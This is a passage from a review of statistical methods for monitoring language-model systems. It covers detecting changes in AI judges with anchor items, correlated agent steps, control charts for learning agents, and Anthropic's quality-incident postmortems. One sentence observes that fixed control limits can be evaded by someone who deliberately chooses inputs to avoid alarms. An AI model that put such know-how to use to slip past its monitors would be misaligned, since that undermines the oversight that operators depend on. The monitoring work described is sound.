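If the anchor monitor raises an alarm first, or within a set number of items after the product monitor does, the verdict is that the judge has changed. If only the product monitor has raised an alarm by the end of that waiting period, the verdict is that the product has become worse.

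Li tested the method on two collections that people had already scored, one of assistant answers and one of summaries. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, and any change came after the first 300. To imitate an unannounced update, Li replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised most average scores by 0.02 to 0.07. In other tests, Li either told the original judge to grade more strictly, which lowered most averages by 0.04 to 0.23, or simulated a drop of 0.25.

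Li also compared the anchor e-process with two older methods on the same anchor scores. The first, a rolling z-test, checked after every new score whether the recent average differed from the original at the 5 percent level. The second, a Page-Hinkley test, used a threshold set on 60 separate unchanged streams to keep false alarms to 10 percent. In each cell, the first figure is for assistant answers and the second for summaries.

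| Method | False alarms with no change | More lenient judge detected | Stricter judge detected | Simulated drop detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-process | 3% / 3% | 97% / 83% | 97% / 100% | 97% / 100% |
| Rolling z-test | 75% / 67% | 73% / 83% | 73% / 83% | 73% / 83% |
| Page-Hinkley | 8% / 3% | 8% / 40% | 65% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

The z-test was the fastest, but it raised an alarm before the judge had changed in 16 of the 60 streams of assistant answers and 10 of the 60 streams of summaries. The Page-Hinkley test kept false alarms within its limit but mostly missed the more lenient judge. This may be partly due to its settings, since any CUSUM-type test is slow to detect a shift smaller than the one it is tuned for. The Page-Hinkley test's false-alarm rate would also rise on streams longer than those Li used to set its threshold, while the e-process's limit holds for streams of any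 length.

The e-process was fairly slow, taking about 500 items to detect the more lenient judge in assistant answers. The judge regraded one anchor for every five live items, so detection took about 100 anchor scores. The false-alarm rates are also imprecise, since two false alarms in 60 streams are compatible with a true rate from 0.4 to 11.5 percent.

Identifying the cause depends on having enough anchors. A stricter judge also lowers the grades of live answers, which may set off the product monitor first. In 60 test cases with streams of assistant answers, only the judge had changed, by the simulated drop. With 200 anchors and one regraded every five items, the rule correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60 cases. With 50 anchors and one regraded every 20 items, it wrongly attributed the drop to the product in 48 of them.

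A longer waiting period also helps. In the tests with stricter instructions, extending it from 50 to 300 items cut verdicts against the product from 29 to 10 in 120 streams of assistant answers, and from 5 to none in 120 streams of summaries. But in half of these streams the product had also become worse, and the study still counts "judge" as the correct verdict. A team that receives a "judge" verdict therefore still has to check its product, especially if the judge has become more lenient, because higher grades can hide a real decline.

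Li notes that the anchors' human scores may become outdated if people's standards change, and that the monitor may miss a change confined to one topic because it pools all topics. Anchors also don't show whether a judge is reliable on new kinds of answers. If users start asking a coding assistant for legal advice, the judge may grade old programming answers as before but fail to recognize bad legal advice. The study replayed stored data, so it doesn't show how the method performs on live traffic.

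### Steps that depend on each other

Xie argues that the natural unit for monitoring a language model is the whole interaction, and represents each one as

Xₜ = (Pₜ, Rₜ, Uₜ)

Here P is the prompt and its context, R is the response, and U is any feedback from users or tools. A function reduces each interaction and the history before it to a score Sₜ, such as a calibration error or whether a user corrected the answer. The team can then apply change-point detection, such as a CUSUM chart, to the scores.

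Xie argues for this approach because tests before release describe a system at one moment, while its users, model, documents, tools and refusal rules can all change later. These changes tend to alter behavior from then on instead of causing isolated errors, and change-point detection is designed to detect such lasting changes. Xie adds that an alarm may also invalidate earlier claims about the system's reliability until someone re-establishes them. This is a position paper without experiments, and it leaves each team to choose the score and find a suitable alarm threshold for data in which each interaction can influence the next.

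The steps of a single task are particularly dependent on one another. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes an automated process that confused two clients with similar details, fetched the wrong profile and correctly applied its risk rules to it. Every step passed its own checks, and the fault took several days to find. In another case, a tool stopped responding in time, so the system used old or default values. These had the right format, so the logs showed no failures while the system wrongly approved some requests. Both cases are one engineer's recollections, without measurements. Pandey recommends recording whether each tool call succeeded, failed or returned incomplete data, so that a team can chart the incomplete ones.

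Treating the steps of a task as independent makes control limits too narrow. Suppose an agent completes 100 tasks a day with 20 tool calls each, and the correlation between the results of any two calls in the same task is 0.3. The variance of the daily failure rate is then larger than for 2,000 independent calls by a factor of

1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7

Three-sigma limits that ignored this would really be at 1.16 standard deviations, and the chart would raise a false alarm about every four days.

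Plotting one result per task avoids the problem and loses little information. Suppose each task has 20 steps, errors are independent, and any error ruins the task. If the error rate per step rises from 1 to 2 percent, the share of failed tasks rises from 18 to 33 percent. Each task provides 0.064 units of evidence if the team records only whether it failed, and 0.078 if it counts every error. The team should still log each step, because a chart of failed tasks doesn't show where the errors began.

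### Agents that learn

Some agents change by design because they store what they learn. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated five GPT-4o mini agents that questioned one another and remembered the answers. The agents had to answer 50 questions, 40 with fixed answers and ten whose correct answers changed from time to time.

At each point in time, the agents answer the same questions, and the monitor turns their answers into embeddings. It measures how much the group's answers differ between every pair of times and reduces these differences to one number for each time, so that times with similar answers get similar numbers. It then plots the numbers on a Shewhart chart.

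With fixed limits based on steps 100 to 300, the chart soon raised repeated alarms, although the agents were only learning. With limits recomputed from the previous 200 steps, most points stayed within them. But as with any rolling baseline, lasting changes eventually become part of the baseline. Helm and colleagues prove that after a sudden, permanent shift, the chart can detect it at better than chance only until new data fills the window, which takes 200 steps here. The proof assumes that points are independent when nothing is wrong, which they acknowledge is not true of their simulation. They also computed the plotted numbers from the whole run at once, so a live version would need a way to place new points on the same scale.

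They conclude that agents that learn need moving limits, which is true if the aim is to avoid alarms about normal learning. But the alarms from the fixed chart are correct if the aim is to know whether the agents still behave as they did during evaluation.

Their simulation also shows why a team should not monitor change alone. In a second version, agents kept their first answer to each question. Their behavior soon stopped changing, so a chart would have shown a process in control, but their accuracy on the ten changing questions fell to about 20 percent, roughly the level of guessing. Comparing answers with an up-to-date answer key would distinguish useful learning from a decline, whether or not the agents' behavior had changed.

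Control limits set for accidental drift give no assurance against someone who deliberately chooses inputs to avoid an alarm.

### Evidence from live systems

There is little published evidence on how well control charts work for language models in real use. Microsoft's monitor and the hourly checks by Chauvin and colleagues ran on live services, but neither study reports both a false-alarm rate and a detection delay for confirmed changes. The most detailed accounts of real failures come from Anthropic, and in those cases users noticed the problems first.

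Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes infrastructure faults that sometimes made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. Complaints began in early August, but the company could not at first distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only late in the month. Its evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2025). Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

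The coding agent's problems in 2026 were similarly hard to find. Neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its employees' use of the agent reproduced them at first. The instruction to keep answers short had passed several weeks of internal testing before release. One evaluation showed a 3 percent drop, but only when Anthropic ran a broader set.

A drop of a few percentage points is hard to detect with a small test set. If a pass rate falls from 70 to 67 percent, a team needs about 1,500 independent results for an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. A daily run of 100 prompts would take about two weeks to produce that many.

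Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations for every change to the coding agent's system prompt, and said it would gradually release changes that might reduce quality. A gradual release also makes monitoring easier. If the company assigns users to the old and new versions at random, both groups send the same mix of requests at the same time, so a change in users cannot explain a difference between them. Detecting a fall from 70 to 67 percent this way takes about 3,000 scored sessions in each group. A widely used product has enough sessions, but a user, a rule or an AI judge has to score each one.
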